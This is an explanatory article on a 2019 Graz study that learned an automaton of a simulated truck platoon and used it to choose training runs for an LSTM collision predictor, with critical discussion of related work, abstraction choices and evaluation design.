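# Bernhard Aichernig and colleagues on learning behaviour models of hybrid systems through testing and machine learning

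## The problem of modelling a system that is part software and part physics

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car with cruise control, computers and networks control a physical process. Engineers simulate such systems to find design faults early, but writing the model by hand takes knowledge of control engineering, software and sensor networks, and sometimes nobody outside the manufacturer can see how the product works. In *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems*, Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues (2019) asked how to obtain a model by running the system and recording what it does, and how to make that model good at predicting dangerous, rare behaviour. Their test case was a collision between two simulated trucks, one automatically following the other.

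The nine authors, all at Graz University of Technology in Austria, came from formal methods (the use of mathematics to specify and check software), control engineering and signal processing. They listed their names alphabetically rather than by contribution. They presented the work at a software testing conference in Paris in October 2019.

Bernhard Aichernig's field is formal methods. Aichernig (2025), in *New Position at JKU*, announced a move on 1 April 2025 to Johannes Kepler University Linz, to head its Institute of Formal Models and Verification, after more than 27 years at Graz with a four-year break in Macau. Aichernig (2025), in *Two Open PhD Positions as Graduate Teaching Assistant*, mentions a role in an Austrian research cluster that combines symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and states, with sub-symbolic AI, which uses learned numerical weights. The 2019 method already used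 both, with an automaton and a neural network.

The trucks and their controllers form a hybrid system, one whose behaviour mixes discrete steps with continuous change. A controller switches from accelerating to braking in a single step, and the gap between the trucks then shrinks or grows smoothly. Most verification problems for hybrid systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The Graz method also treats the system as a black box: the tester can set inputs, read outputs and reset it, and uses nothing about its code or equations. (The team had in fact written the truck simulation themselves.)

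### An automaton and a network

A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine that gives one output for each input, depending on its current state. Formally it is a tuple $\langle I, O, Q, q_0, \delta, \lambda\rangle$: a set $I$ of inputs, a set $O$ of outputs, a set $Q$ of states with a starting state $q_0$, a function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a function $\lambda$ that gives the output. Take a toy brake controller whose sensor reports either "clear" or "close", and which starts in the state "cruising":

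| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruising | clear | no change | cruising |
| cruising | close | apply brakes | braking |
| braking | close | no change | braking |
| braking | clear | release brakes | cruising |

The input "close" gives "apply brakes" in one state and "no change" in the other, so the state acts as the machine's memory.

A recurrent neural network has a memory too, made of numbers. At each time step $i$ it takes an input vector $x_i$, here the leading truck's acceleration and change of direction, and updates a hidden vector

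$$h_i = \sigma(W_x x_i + W_h h_{i-1} + b_h),$$

from which it computes a prediction $y_i = W_y h_i + b_y$, here the speeds of both trucks and the distance between them. The function $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear one such as the hyperbolic tangent. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ until the predictions come close to the recorded outputs. Because $h_{i-1}$ feeds into $h_i$, an early braking command can still affect a distance predicted many steps later.

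A tester can trace a path through a Mealy machine to any output it contains, which makes it a good guide for choosing tests, but its outputs are only labels such as "crash". A neural network returns actual speeds and distances, but its quality depends on the runs it was trained on. The Graz team first learned a Mealy machine, which grew to 6,011 states, using a mapper, which translates between signals and symbols. They then used the machine to choose training runs for the network.

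### Learning an automaton by experiment

Active automata learning builds a finite-state machine that models a black box, called the system under learning, by choosing inputs, running them and observing the outputs. Most algorithms follow a scheme that Dana Angluin introduced in 1987. Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A research agenda for active automata learning* as a game in which a learner asks a teacher two kinds of question.

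In an output query, the learner asks which outputs follow a given sequence of inputs. If the system is a black box, the teacher answers by resetting it and running the sequence. The learner assigns two input sequences to the same state if every continuation tried so far produces the same outputs after both, and to different states otherwise.

Once the learner has a complete hypothesis, it uses an equivalence query to check whether the hypothesis behaves exactly like the system. The teacher confirms that it does or returns a counterexample, an input sequence on which the two differ. Suppose a learner has tried only single inputs on the toy controller. A one-state hypothesis in which "close" always produces "apply brakes" fits all the outputs so far. The sequence "close, close" refutes that hypothesis because the second output is "no change", so the learner adds the state "braking".

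Nobody can answer an equivalence query with certainty for a real black box, because the possible input sequences are endless. In *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing*, Aichernig, Mostowski and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to run a finite number of tests and accept the hypothesis if all of them pass. A finite set of tests can prove the hypothesis correct only if someone knows an upper bound on the number of states in the system, and even then the set grows exponentially with the number of states the hypothesis still lacks. With 21 possible inputs and five missing states, the worst case involves every sequence of five inputs, about four million of them. In practice, testers try to find counterexamples quickly instead of seeking proof, so a hypothesis that passes every test may still be wrong.

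The tests usually come from the hypothesis. Deriving test cases from a model of the system is called model-based testing, and its persistent problem is that complete, up-to-date models hardly ever exist. Learning can supply the model, using the answers it needs from testing.

Physical systems make all of this harder. Automata-learning algorithms need a finite alphabet, but sensors produce numbers that vary over time, so someone must divide the numbers into ranges. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning*, explain that coarse ranges merge situations in which the system behaves differently, while fine ones produce too many symbols and a needlessly complex model. They also consider active learning demanding for cyber-physical systems because it requires many runs, so they learn from recorded runs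 instead. The many runs are less of a problem for the Graz study than they would be for a road test, because a simulated truck is easy to reset. Learning from recordings also requires a varied set of them, which is hard to obtain for crashes. Fortz and colleagues still list models that combine timing with continuous change among the field's open challenges.

### Platoons and the limits of a stability proof

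A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each follower automatically keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Short gaps fit more vehicles onto a road and save fuel, because the followers meet less air resistance. Each follower measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and in some designs it also receives that vehicle's desired acceleration by radio. Graz has a testbed of remote-controlled trucks for platooning experiments, and the team's simulation modelled those trucks.

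If the leader brakes a little, each follower should brake no harder than the vehicle ahead. Control engineers call this requirement string stability, meaning that disturbances must not grow as they pass down the line. One common formulation uses a control signal $\chi_i$ in each vehicle and requires $\|\chi_i\| \le \theta\,\|\chi_{i-1}\|$ with $\theta \le 1$, where the double bars measure the overall size of the signal over time. If each follower amplified a disturbance by a tenth, the disturbance would be 2.6 times as large by the tenth follower.

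Many controllers have mathematical proofs of stability. Aichernig and colleagues considered these proofs an important foundation, but pointed out that a real platoon seldom meets every assumption behind them, such as perfect sensing and communication.

Later work gives examples of the problem. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, revisit an earlier controller whose safety proof assumed that a vehicle can always apply the force the controller requests. In an emergency the controller may request more braking than the brakes can deliver, and the guarantee may then fail. String stability is no protection here, since a platoon can damp small speed changes and still crash under hard braking. Their new controller adds a margin of roughly

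$$\frac{v_i^2 - v_{i-1}^2}{2g(c - \varpi)}$$

whenever the follower's speed $v_i$ exceeds its predecessor's speed $v_{i-1}$. Here $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, $c$ is the braking strength that every vehicle is sure to have, as a multiple of $g$, and $\varpi$ allows for the worst slope and disturbance. For a follower at 20 metres per second behind a vehicle at 15, with $c = 0.8$ and $\varpi = 0.1$, the margin is about 13 metres. The new proof holds as long as those bounds do. It also assumes instantaneous measurements of distance and speed, so it does not cover a late radar reading.

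Wireless communication causes a similar problem, because many proofs allow for delays only up to a fixed bound, while wireless delays are random and occasionally exceed it. In *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays*, Aguilera, Jaque and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual bound with a condition on the whole distribution of delays. In their numerical example, every delay must still stay below about 238 milliseconds. Their guarantee also concerns an average over the random delays, so a single journey can turn out worse. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) cites other analyses that allow for packet loss and noise, so theorists have gradually been closing the gaps that the Graz authors named.

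The Graz team dealt with such uncertainties by including them in a detailed simulation and testing that. As a first step, they simulated only the leader and one follower. Trakas and colleagues note that a single follower cannot show how a disturbance travels through a platoon. The Graz experiments therefore provide evidence about collisions but do not test string stability.

### Why crashes are scarce in the data

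A network needs examples of collisions to learn to recognise the run-up to one, and ordinary driving supplies very few. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded only hundreds of crashes, compared with thousands of near-crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of rare safety-critical events and driving environments that vary in many dimensions, so that the few recorded events cover little of what could happen.

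Crashes are harmless in a simulator, but most random runs still won't produce one. If a collision required one particular series of eight commands, each chosen from six, random driving would hit it about once in 1.7 million tries. The real odds are better because many different series lead to a collision. Even so, when the Graz team explored their simulation systematically through automata learning, about 260,000 tests produced only 2,841 collisions, or 1.1%. A network trained on such data could be right 98.9% of the time by never predicting a crash. The team concluded that neither operating data nor random runs would be enough, and that the tests had to target the rare conditions.

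### Meinke's platoon study of 2017

Karl Meinke, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, had learned automata from a simulated platoon two years earlier. He used learning-based testing, which tests a system with the help of a model learned from it. He mainly wanted to know how well a multi-core version of the testing tool LBTest would scale to longer platoons. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) includes the work among the field's case studies.

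The simulator moved the vehicles in a straight line. Each test was a sequence of pedal commands to the lead vehicle. There were 21 possible commands: no pedal, ten strengths of acceleration and ten of braking. Each command lasted five simulated seconds, after which the tool recorded whether each gap between vehicles was too small, too large or good. Meinke planted faults by replacing smooth functions in the distance controller with crude straight-line approximations, and ran platoons of two to six vehicles. For six vehicles, 1.5 million tests over 20 hours and 25 minutes produced a model with 64,671 states.

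To measure accuracy, the tool ran random input sequences on both the model and the simulator and counted how often their output sequences were identical. They matched for 9.4% of the sequences with two or three vehicles and 6.0% with six. Aichernig and colleagues took the 9.4% as a sign that the models did not generalise to collision scenarios and so could not predict collisions, though they acknowledged that verifying the controller had not been Meinke's main purpose.

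The figure is weaker evidence than they took it to be, because a single wrong label makes the whole sequence count as a failure. Meinke's tests averaged around twelve commands, and if errors were independent, a model that was right at 82% of the steps would reproduce a full sequence of twelve only about 9% of the time. Errors in an automaton probably cluster, since a model that has entered the wrong state tends to stay wrong, so this calculation illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate Meinke's accuracy per step. The percentage also treats all outputs alike, so it doesn't show whether a model mislabels harmless gaps or dangerous ones.

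The incomplete models still revealed real faults. A search of the six-vehicle model found 50,076 states where the gap was too large and 101 where it was too small, and Meinke confirmed the errors by running the corresponding tests on the simulator. The two-vehicle model, with 8,826 states, revealed only the gaps that were too large. In *Quantitative Safety Analysis of a Coordinated Emergency Brake Protocol for Vehicle Platoons*, Bergenhem and Meinke (2018) then used learning-based testing to estimate safe time gaps between vehicles, taking into account packet loss measured on the road.

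However, finding faults and predicting crashes place different demands on a model. A tester who suspects a fault can rerun the sequence on the simulator and discard a false alarm, but a monitor has to warn of a crash before it happens, without a second run. The Graz group's doubt about using such automata for prediction is therefore reasonable, though the 9.4% figure does not establish it. Their own automaton was also incomplete, and they used it much as Meinke had used his, to find sequences worth running, while using the network for prediction.

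## Turning the platoon into a finite-state machine and generating tests from it

The Graz team modelled their remote-controlled trucks in Simulink, a program for simulating physical systems together with their controllers. In the full version of *Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems Through Combining Model-Based Testing* (2019), the interface to this simulation has five variables. The tester sets the leader's acceleration and orientation and observes the distance between the trucks and each truck's speed. The team samples the simulation every 250 milliseconds.

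### The mapper

An automata-learning algorithm works with symbols, so the team placed a mapper between the algorithm and the simulation. The mapper has five parts:

- a finite set $I$ of input symbols
- a finite set $O$ of output symbols
- a function $\gamma$ that gives the concrete values to apply for each input symbol
- a function $d$ that gives the number of seconds for which to apply them
- a function $\alpha$ that turns measured values into an output symbol

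The six input symbols are commands that control the leading truck's speed but not its steering. The command "fast-acc" accelerates the truck strongly and "slow-acc" gently, while "hard-brake" slows it strongly and "brake" gently. The command "const" keeps the speed constant, and "const_l" does so for longer. A fast-acc or hard-brake lasts half a second, and a const_l lasts two seconds. Meinke's pedal commands lasted five seconds each, so the Graz mapper allows much finer timing of braking manoeuvres but requires longer command sequences.

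For outputs, the mapper divides the distance between the trucks into seven ranges. It returns "crash" when the trucks collide and "reverse" when the leader starts to drive backwards. After either one, it ignores the rest of the run. The automaton therefore contains no behaviour after a collision, and no collisions in which the leader backs into the follower. That exclusion makes sense for a platoon on a road, but the team chose it and the learner cannot correct it.

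### Three commands worked through

Take the sequence fast-acc, const_l, hard-brake. Each command starts when the previous one ends, so command $k$ starts at

$$t_k = d(i_1) + \dots + d(i_{k-1}).$$

The mapper reads the output at $t_{k+1} - t_s/2$, where $t_s$ is the sampling interval of 0.25 seconds. This is 0.125 seconds before the next command, when the current command has had most of its effect.

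To follow the leader's speed, suppose that it starts from rest, that fast-acc and hard-brake change its speed by 1 metre per second every second, and that it obeys at once. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

| Command | Start | Output reading | Ideal leader speed at the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast-acc | 0 s | 0.375 s | 0.375 m/s |
| const_l | 0.5 s | 2.375 s | 0.5 m/s |
| hard-brake | 2.5 s | 2.875 s | 0.125 m/s |

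The hard-brake ends at 3 seconds, when the leader has just come to a halt. A second hard-brake would apply the same negative acceleration to the stationary truck, so its ideal speed at the next reading would be −0.375 metres per second, and the mapper would return "reverse".

The learner receives only three output symbols from this run, one for each command. A recording of the same three seconds at 250-millisecond intervals has about twelve time steps, each with actual speeds and distances. The neural network later trains on recordings of this kind, so one simulation run provides data for both models.

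In this example, whether a hard-brake leads to "reverse" depends on the leader's speed, but the mapper's outputs describe the distance. The automaton therefore has to represent the speed indirectly, with different states for command histories that leave the leader at different speeds.

### The learning run

The team learned the automaton with an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, using LearnLib, a Java library for automata learning. The algorithm stores its observations in a tree. Each leaf is a state of the hypothesis, and each inner node holds an input sequence that produces different outputs in some states than in others. To find which state a new command sequence leads to, the learner starts at the root. It runs the new sequence followed by the one stored at the node, takes the branch that matches the outputs, and repeats this at each node until it reaches a leaf.

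Angluin's original algorithm keeps a table instead, and runs every sequence with every distinguishing continuation found so far. A tree usually needs far fewer runs. A perfectly balanced binary tree would need at most 13 to place a sequence among 6,011 states. But with a tree, the learner forms hypotheses from less evidence and relies more on equivalence tests to find mistakes.

The Graz run went through 841 rounds, each ending with a new hypothesis to test, and the hypothesis grew by about seven states per round. The final one had 6,011 states and therefore 36,066 transitions, one for each combination of state and command. The run used about 260,000 tests in total, or roughly seven per transition.

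The team stopped learning the automaton before it was complete. An incomplete automaton cannot prove that the trucks never collide, since the missing states might contain collisions, but it is good enough for choosing tests. If it predicts a crash after some command sequence and the simulated trucks do not crash, the test doesn't provide an example of a crash. The recorded speeds and distances are still correct, though, and the network can learn from a near miss. Errors in the automaton therefore make the search for crashes less efficient without putting false data into the training set.

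People can also examine an automaton's structure, and by inspecting what they had learned, Aichernig and colleagues saw a reason to add the long constant-speed command, const_l. Without it, two seconds of steady driving would take four half-second commands in a row. A random choice among the other five commands would produce that sequence at a given point once in 625 tries, while a random choice among six commands picks const_l once in six. The extra command therefore makes short tests more likely to reach situations that build up over seconds.

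### Four ways to choose training runs

The team compared four strategies for generating command sequences. All four use the same mapper and simulation, so they differ only in which sequences they run.

Random testing strings together commands chosen at random. It needs no automaton and serves as the baseline.

The sequences that the learner ran while building the automaton can be reused as tests. They require no additional runs, and they explore the system more systematically than random driving because the learner searches for differences between states. But they were selected to build an automaton, so they do not favour collisions.

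Transition coverage generates new tests from the finished automaton to use as many of its transitions as possible. The generator picks a transition at random, follows a path to it, adds a few random commands and repeats until the test is long enough. It then selects, from a large pool of such tests, those that together cover the most transitions. Rarely visited transitions therefore count as much as those of ordinary driving, and transitions that lead to crashes are included but get no priority.

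Output-directed testing generates tests that the automaton predicts will end in a chosen output, here "crash". Each test consists of a prefix, an interfix and a suffix. The following invented automaton has three states, starts in "stopped" and is small enough to trace by hand. Each table cell gives the output and the next state.

| State | fast-acc | const | hard-brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | wide gap; moving | wide gap; stopped | reverse; run ends |
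| moving | wide gap; fast | wide gap; moving | narrow gap; stopped |
| fast | wide gap; fast | wide gap; fast | crash; run ends |

The algorithm first draws a random command sequence of random length as the prefix. Say that it draws fast-acc, const, which leads from "stopped" to "moving". It then picks a state at random and looks for a path to it, which becomes the interfix. If it picks "stopped", the interfix is a single hard-brake. Finally, it searches for a path from there to a transition with the output "crash". The shortest one is fast-acc, fast-acc, hard-brake, and this is the suffix. The complete test is

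$$\underbrace{\text{fast-acc, const}}_{\text{prefix}},\ \underbrace{\text{hard-brake}}_{\text{interfix}},\ \underbrace{\text{fast-acc, fast-acc, hard-brake}}_{\text{suffix}}.$$

If the prefix had been a single hard-brake, the output "reverse" would have ended the run. No path leads from there to a crash, so the algorithm would have discarded the attempt and drawn a new prefix.

The suffix alone would be enough to cause a predicted crash, but a generator that always took the shortest path from the start would produce the same three commands every time. A network trained only on that run could learn to recognise one manoeuvre and miss all others. The interfix spreads the tests over the whole automaton, and the random prefix varies the trucks' speeds and distances at the start of the final manoeuvre.

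Output-directed testing can only target crashes that the automaton contains, and those come from collisions already observed during learning. If an entirely different kind of collision lies in the unexplored part of the system, the method will find it only by accident, when the simulation departs from a predicted path. Random testing does not have this bias, but it would need a very large number of runs to benefit from that.

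### How a poor abstraction spoils the automaton

The procedure depends on the mapper, which the team designed by hand. Its input symbols determine which situations the tests can create. If a collision occurs only when the leader brakes with medium force, or in the middle of a bend, no sequence of the six commands will produce it. All four strategies share this limitation, and a longer learning run would not remove it.

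The output ranges can also make different situations look the same. Two runs may end with the distance in the same range, so the mapper returns the same symbol for both, even though the follower is closing in quickly in one and falling back in the other. If the learner has not yet tried a continuation that separates them, it assigns them to the same state, and the automaton predicts the same future for a dangerous situation and a harmless one. If a later test reveals the difference, for instance because a hard-brake causes a crash in only one case, the learner has to split the state.

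A system with continuous speeds and distances can require such splits repeatedly. Two of the nine authors, Aichernig and Martin Tappler, later described this as a general drawback of the approach in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023). They and their colleagues wrote that the state spaces of such automata "explode" because the automata are deterministic, and cited both the 2019 paper and Meinke's study as examples.

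A deterministic automaton has only one output for each state and input, so it cannot record that a hard-brake at a certain distance leads to a crash in three cases out of ten. It needs separate states for the cases that end in a crash and those that don't, and for every earlier difference in speed or distance that determines the outcome. Six commands allow 7,776 sequences of length five, which is more than the 6,011 states of the Graz automaton. Many of those sequences lead to situations that fall into the same ranges, so the number of states grows more slowly than the number of sequences, but it has no natural limit. The 2023 work avoided the problem by learning a probabilistic model.

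The criticism is fair, and it explains why the team could not let the learner finish. It matters less for the 2019 method than for one that needs a complete automaton, because a partial automaton can still guide testing. It becomes a practical problem when the system grows, because adding trucks, steering commands or finer distance ranges would create more states. The learner would then use more of its tests distinguishing harmless situations before it reached the dangerous ones.

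*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that guarantees proved on a finite model carry over to the real system only if the model includes everything the system can do. Its list of common mistakes includes leaving out states or transitions, and removing "degenerate" behaviour without justification. The Graz automaton leaves out transitions that the learner never discovered, and the mapper cuts off every run at "reverse". Both omissions are acceptable in a tool for choosing tests, but because of them the automaton cannot serve as evidence that the platoon is safe.

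### Letting data choose the ranges

In August 2026, Ayoughi and colleagues published MELA, a method that derives the ranges from recorded data. They classify the abstraction in the 2019 study as manual. MELA sets the ranges using labels for the system's state. It can derive these labels from the data, but in both case studies the observed outputs already supplied them. One case study covers a commercial intrusion detection system in a network router, which reports one of five states from "Safe" to "Alert". The other covers a simulated aircraft autopilot, where the label describes how well the aircraft has reached its target altitude.

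For each numeric input, MELA trains a decision tree to predict the system's state from that input alone. The tree sorts readings into groups by checking whether the number lies below certain thresholds. MELA keeps a group only if it is large enough and most of its readings belong to the same state, and it uses the thresholds around those groups as the limits of the ranges. In the router example, it divided the number of network connections at 454 and 3,500 because the system's state tended to change around those values.

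If the ranges are too coarse, two recordings can contradict each other by having the same symbols up to some point and then different states. MELA then grows a deeper tree, which gives finer ranges, and deletes recordings only if contradictions remain. In the two case studies it deleted only 0.1% of the recordings, but the authors acknowledge that deletion may remove rare behaviour, which matters most in a search for collisions.

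Compared with a version that used "expertise-based ranges", MELA produced automata that on average had 49.20% fewer states and transitions and were 41.71% more accurate. The reduction varied widely. MELA needed 3 states instead of 290 in one router experiment, but 121 instead of 178 in another. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant in nine of 15 comparisons. *Enhancing Automata Learning with Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi and Sabetzadeh, 2024), an earlier version of the work, covered only the router and reported a 67.5% reduction in size and a 28% improvement in accuracy.

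These figures show that the position of the limits of the input ranges matters a great deal even when their number stays the same, but they do not show that MELA would beat a mapper like the one from Graz. Experts and documentation determined which inputs the comparison version used, but it divided each input into as many ranges as MELA had chosen, all of equal width. An engineer who knows the system would probably not use equal widths. In the autopilot experiments that used only the throttle, the equal division left a single input symbol, so the automaton could not distinguish one throttle setting from another.

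MELA's passive learning from recordings suited the router because, as Ayoughi and Sabetzadeh explain, an intrusion detection system does not support the repeated queries that active learning needs. If the automaton is not accurate enough, MELA generates more random runs. The Graz team could instead use queries to reach situations that random runs seldom produce.

Rare events would also cause trouble in MELA's decision trees. In the published experiments, a group of readings had to contain at least 20% of the data, and at least 70% of the group had to share one state. A group for "crash" could meet both thresholds only if crashes made up at least 14% of all readings. In the Graz learning run, 1.1% of the tests ended in a collision, and the share of individual readings would be even smaller. With those settings, MELA would never learn a limit for the distances at which the trucks collide. The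 user can lower both thresholds or first collect more collisions with directed tests.

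## Training the network and judging its crash predictions

The Graz team trained the same kind of neural network on each strategy's set of recorded simulator runs, so differences in accuracy between the networks should come from the choice and number of runs.

### The network

In a plain recurrent network, the influence of an early input tends to fade. If each step preserved 90% of it, 1.5% would remain after 40 steps, which is ten seconds at the team's sampling interval of 250 milliseconds. But the trucks' speed when the leader brakes may well depend on commands from ten seconds earlier.

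The team used an LSTM network, a recurrent neural network whose cells can keep or discard information over many time steps. In the usual version, each step $i$ updates a cell state $c_i$ as well as the hidden vector $h_i$:

$$c_i = f_i \odot c_{i-1} + g_i \odot \tilde{c}_i, \qquad h_i = o_i \odot \tanh(c_i).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network uses the current input and the previous hidden vector to compute $\tilde{c}_i$, which holds new information, and the gates $f_i$, $g_i$ and $o_i$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The gate $f_i$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, $g_i$ how much new information is added, and $o_i$ how much of the result goes into the hidden vector. If $f_i$ stayed at 0.99, about two thirds of an entry in the cell state would remain after 40 steps.

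The network had 100 LSTM cells, two inputs (the leader's acceleration and change of direction) and three outputs (both speeds and the distance). The recordings differed in length, so the team padded them to 256 steps, or 64 seconds.

Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted outputs $\hat{y}_i$ and the recorded outputs $y_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

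Training lasted 500 epochs, or passes through the training set. The team trained the network from ten random sets of starting weights and averaged the results, because a single run can turn out unusually well or badly. Smaller training sets did not get extra epochs, so a network with 200,000 training sequences processed 40 times as many sequences as one with 5,000.

Recurrent networks are still popular for such work, according to *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey of methods for building models of dynamic systems from data. The survey describes transformers, the architecture behind large language models, as a promising alternative.

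### From predicted distances to predicted crashes

The network predicts how the distance develops, and the team counted a run as a predicted crash if the predicted distance fell below a threshold. The loss $L$ has no term for crashes. The network receives the leader's acceleration at every step, so it predicts only the effects of the leader's manoeuvres.

A low loss does not guarantee good crash predictions. If the trucks come within 3 centimetres of each other without touching, a predicted distance that is 5 centimetres too low mislabels this near miss as a crash but adds little to the loss. An error of 50 centimetres while the trucks are far apart adds a hundred times as much and leaves the label unchanged. If most training runs keep the trucks far apart, the network can reduce its loss most by improving predictions that have no bearing on collisions, which is a good reason to choose the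 runs deliberately.

The team used two scores. The classification error is the share of sequences that the network labels wrongly, either by missing a crash or by predicting one that does not happen. The F1-score combines the correctly predicted crashes (TP, for true positives), the false alarms (FP) and the missed crashes (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The F1-score is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for one that detects no crash. Its formula leaves out runs that the network correctly labels as safe. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on scoring language models that act as judges, criticises the F1-score for this omission and for depending on how common the positive cases are.

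### The results

The evaluation set contained 86,800 sequences, of which 19.7%, or about 17,100, ended in a crash. A network that never predicted a crash would have a classification error of 19.7% on it. Aichernig and colleagues obtained these average errors:

| Strategy | Training sequences | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 200,000 | 7.23% |
| Reuse of the learning tests | 200,000 | 2.77% |
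| Transition coverage | 1,000 | 6.16% |
| Output-directed testing | 500 | 5.22% |
| Output-directed testing | 5,000 | 2.55% |

Output-directed testing, which uses the automaton to steer runs towards crashes, did better with 500 sequences than random testing did with 200,000. Transition coverage, which doesn't prioritise crashes, also did better than random testing while using a tiny fraction of the data. Part of the benefit therefore comes from covering the system's behaviour evenly, not just from collecting more crashes.

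The network trained on the learning tests did slightly worse than the one trained on output-directed tests, even though its training set probably contained about twice as many crashes. If output-directed testing produced crashes at the same rate in training as in the evaluation set, its 5,000 training sequences contained about 1,000 crashes. The learning tests had a crash rate of 1.1%, so 200,000 of them contained about 2,200.

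The networks also predicted the timing of collisions fairly accurately. In the two timing results the team reported, the networks placed 90.9% and 97.3% of crashes within one time step (0.25 seconds) of the true moment.

### Missed crashes and false alarms

A missed crash and a false alarm count equally in the classification error, though they have very different consequences. The error and the F1-score together are enough to separate them. If $E$ is the total number of wrong labels, the definition of the F1-score gives

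$$TP = \frac{E \cdot F_1}{2\,(1 - F_1)}.$$

For random testing with 200,000 sequences, $E$ is 7.23% of 86,800, or about 6,280, and the F1-score was about 0.809. The network therefore detected about 13,300 crashes and missed about 3,800. For output-directed testing with 5,000 sequences, $E$ is about 2,210 and the F1-score was about 0.936.

| Derived from average scores | Random testing, 200,000 | Output-directed testing, 5,000 |
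|---|---|---|
| Missed crashes | 3,800 | 900 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Share of crashes detected | 78% | 95% |
| Share of safe runs with a false alarm | 3.5% | 1.9% |

These counts are approximate because the scores are averages over ten networks, and averages do not satisfy the formula exactly. Rounding also matters, since a change of 0.001 in the output-directed network's F1-score would shift its missed crashes by almost 300. The broad pattern still holds. Output-directed testing roughly halved false alarms and cut missed crashes, the more dangerous mistake, by about three quarters.

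### How much testing the method saves

Aichernig and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their method reduced the classification error for crashes "by a factor of five" and reached a similar F1-score with up to three orders of magnitude fewer training samples. The Graz laboratory's April 2020 summary repeats both claims.

In the table, the error falls from 7.23% to 2.55%, a factor of 2.8, which is a large improvement but smaller than the abstract suggests. A factor of five could still be right for training sets of equal size. With 5,000 sequences each, random testing would have to give an error of about 12.8%, which is plausible given that 200,000 random sequences left an error of 7.23%.

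Using 500 output-directed sequences instead of 200,000 random ones reduces the number of samples 400-fold. A reduction of three orders of magnitude, or 1,000-fold, would require 200 output-directed sequences to match the 200,000 random ones. This is conceivable, because the 500 output-directed sequences gave a clearly lower error than the random ones.

Random testing is a weak baseline, however. Output-directed testing reached an error of 2.55% with 5,000 sequences, while reusing the learning tests took 200,000 sequences, 40 times as many, to reach 2.77%.

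All these ratios count only the sequences used to train the network. Output-directed testing also needs the automaton, which took the team about 260,000 tests to learn. The 500 output-directed sequences therefore required about 260,500 simulator runs in total. Random testing required 200,000, so it would have saved runs if its accuracy was sufficient.

The learning tests have already been run by the time the automaton exists, so using them to train the network requires no further testing. Compared with them, running 5,000 additional output-directed tests lowers the error by 0.22 percentage points, or about 190 sequences in the evaluation set. The main benefit of the output-directed tests is that training the network takes far less computation with 5,000 sequences than with 200,000.

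A quarter of a million runs is manageable on a simulator, but on physical trucks, at one minute per run, it would take about six months of driving day and night, not counting the time spent resetting the trucks or repairing them after collisions.

Two considerations support the team's way of counting. The same automaton can generate tests for other outputs, such as a dangerously narrow gap, so the tests used to learn it can serve several purposes. The team may also have learned a larger automaton than it needed. A smaller one, learned from 20,000 tests for example, might have guided the search for crashes nearly as well, and the method would then have saved tests overall. Repeating the experiment with automata of different sizes would show whether a smaller one is enough.

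### Where the evaluation set came from

The team generated the evaluation set with output-directed testing for class balance. Random runs would have produced few crashes, and the team wanted enough to measure how well the networks detected them. But this choice favours the network trained on output-directed tests, because its training runs had the same three-part structure as the evaluation runs, whereas the other networks had not been trained on runs of this kind.

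Evaluating the network reliably required many crashes. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) argue against the common advice that a test set should contain rare cases at their natural frequency. If crashes occurred once in 1,000 runs, an evaluation set of 86,800 natural runs would contain only about 87, and a network's measured detection rate could easily be off by several percentage points through chance. A set enriched with crashes gives a much more precise estimate of that rate, and a simple calculation can then correct the results for the natural frequency.

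That argument justifies the 19.7% share of crashes but not the use of a single generator. The correction is valid only if the crashes and safe runs in the evaluation set resemble those in real use. Taking the crashes from several sources would have kept the balance without favouring one strategy. For instance, the team could have used some of the 2,841 collisions from the learning run, provided it kept those out of the training data.

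It is hard to say how much of the measured advantage comes from this resemblance. The learning tests also differ from the evaluation runs, yet the network trained on them came within 0.22 points of the best result. Since this difference did not prevent a low error, random testing probably did poorly because it produced too few informative runs. The small lead of output-directed testing over the learning tests is much less certain, and a different evaluation set might reverse it.

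*DreamTest* (2026) addresses both problems in its experimental design. It trains models to predict when a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, will fail. It evaluates each model on situations like those in its training data and on situations from a different distribution. It also allows every method the same amount of simulation to check the failures it proposes, then counts the new failures each one finds. An equivalent test of the Graz networks would add evaluation runs from ordinary driving, random testing and transition coverage.

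### What happens when crashes are rare

In the evaluation set, about 93% of the output-directed network's crash predictions were correct. This share, called precision, depends on how often crashes occur. Brabec and colleagues give the formula for any frequency $\eta$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TPR \cdot \eta}{TPR \cdot \eta + FPR \cdot (1-\eta)}.$$

$TPR$ is the share of crashes that the network detects, and $FPR$ is the share of safe runs in which it predicts a crash. For the output-directed network, the derived $TPR$ is 0.946 and the derived $FPR$ is 0.0186.

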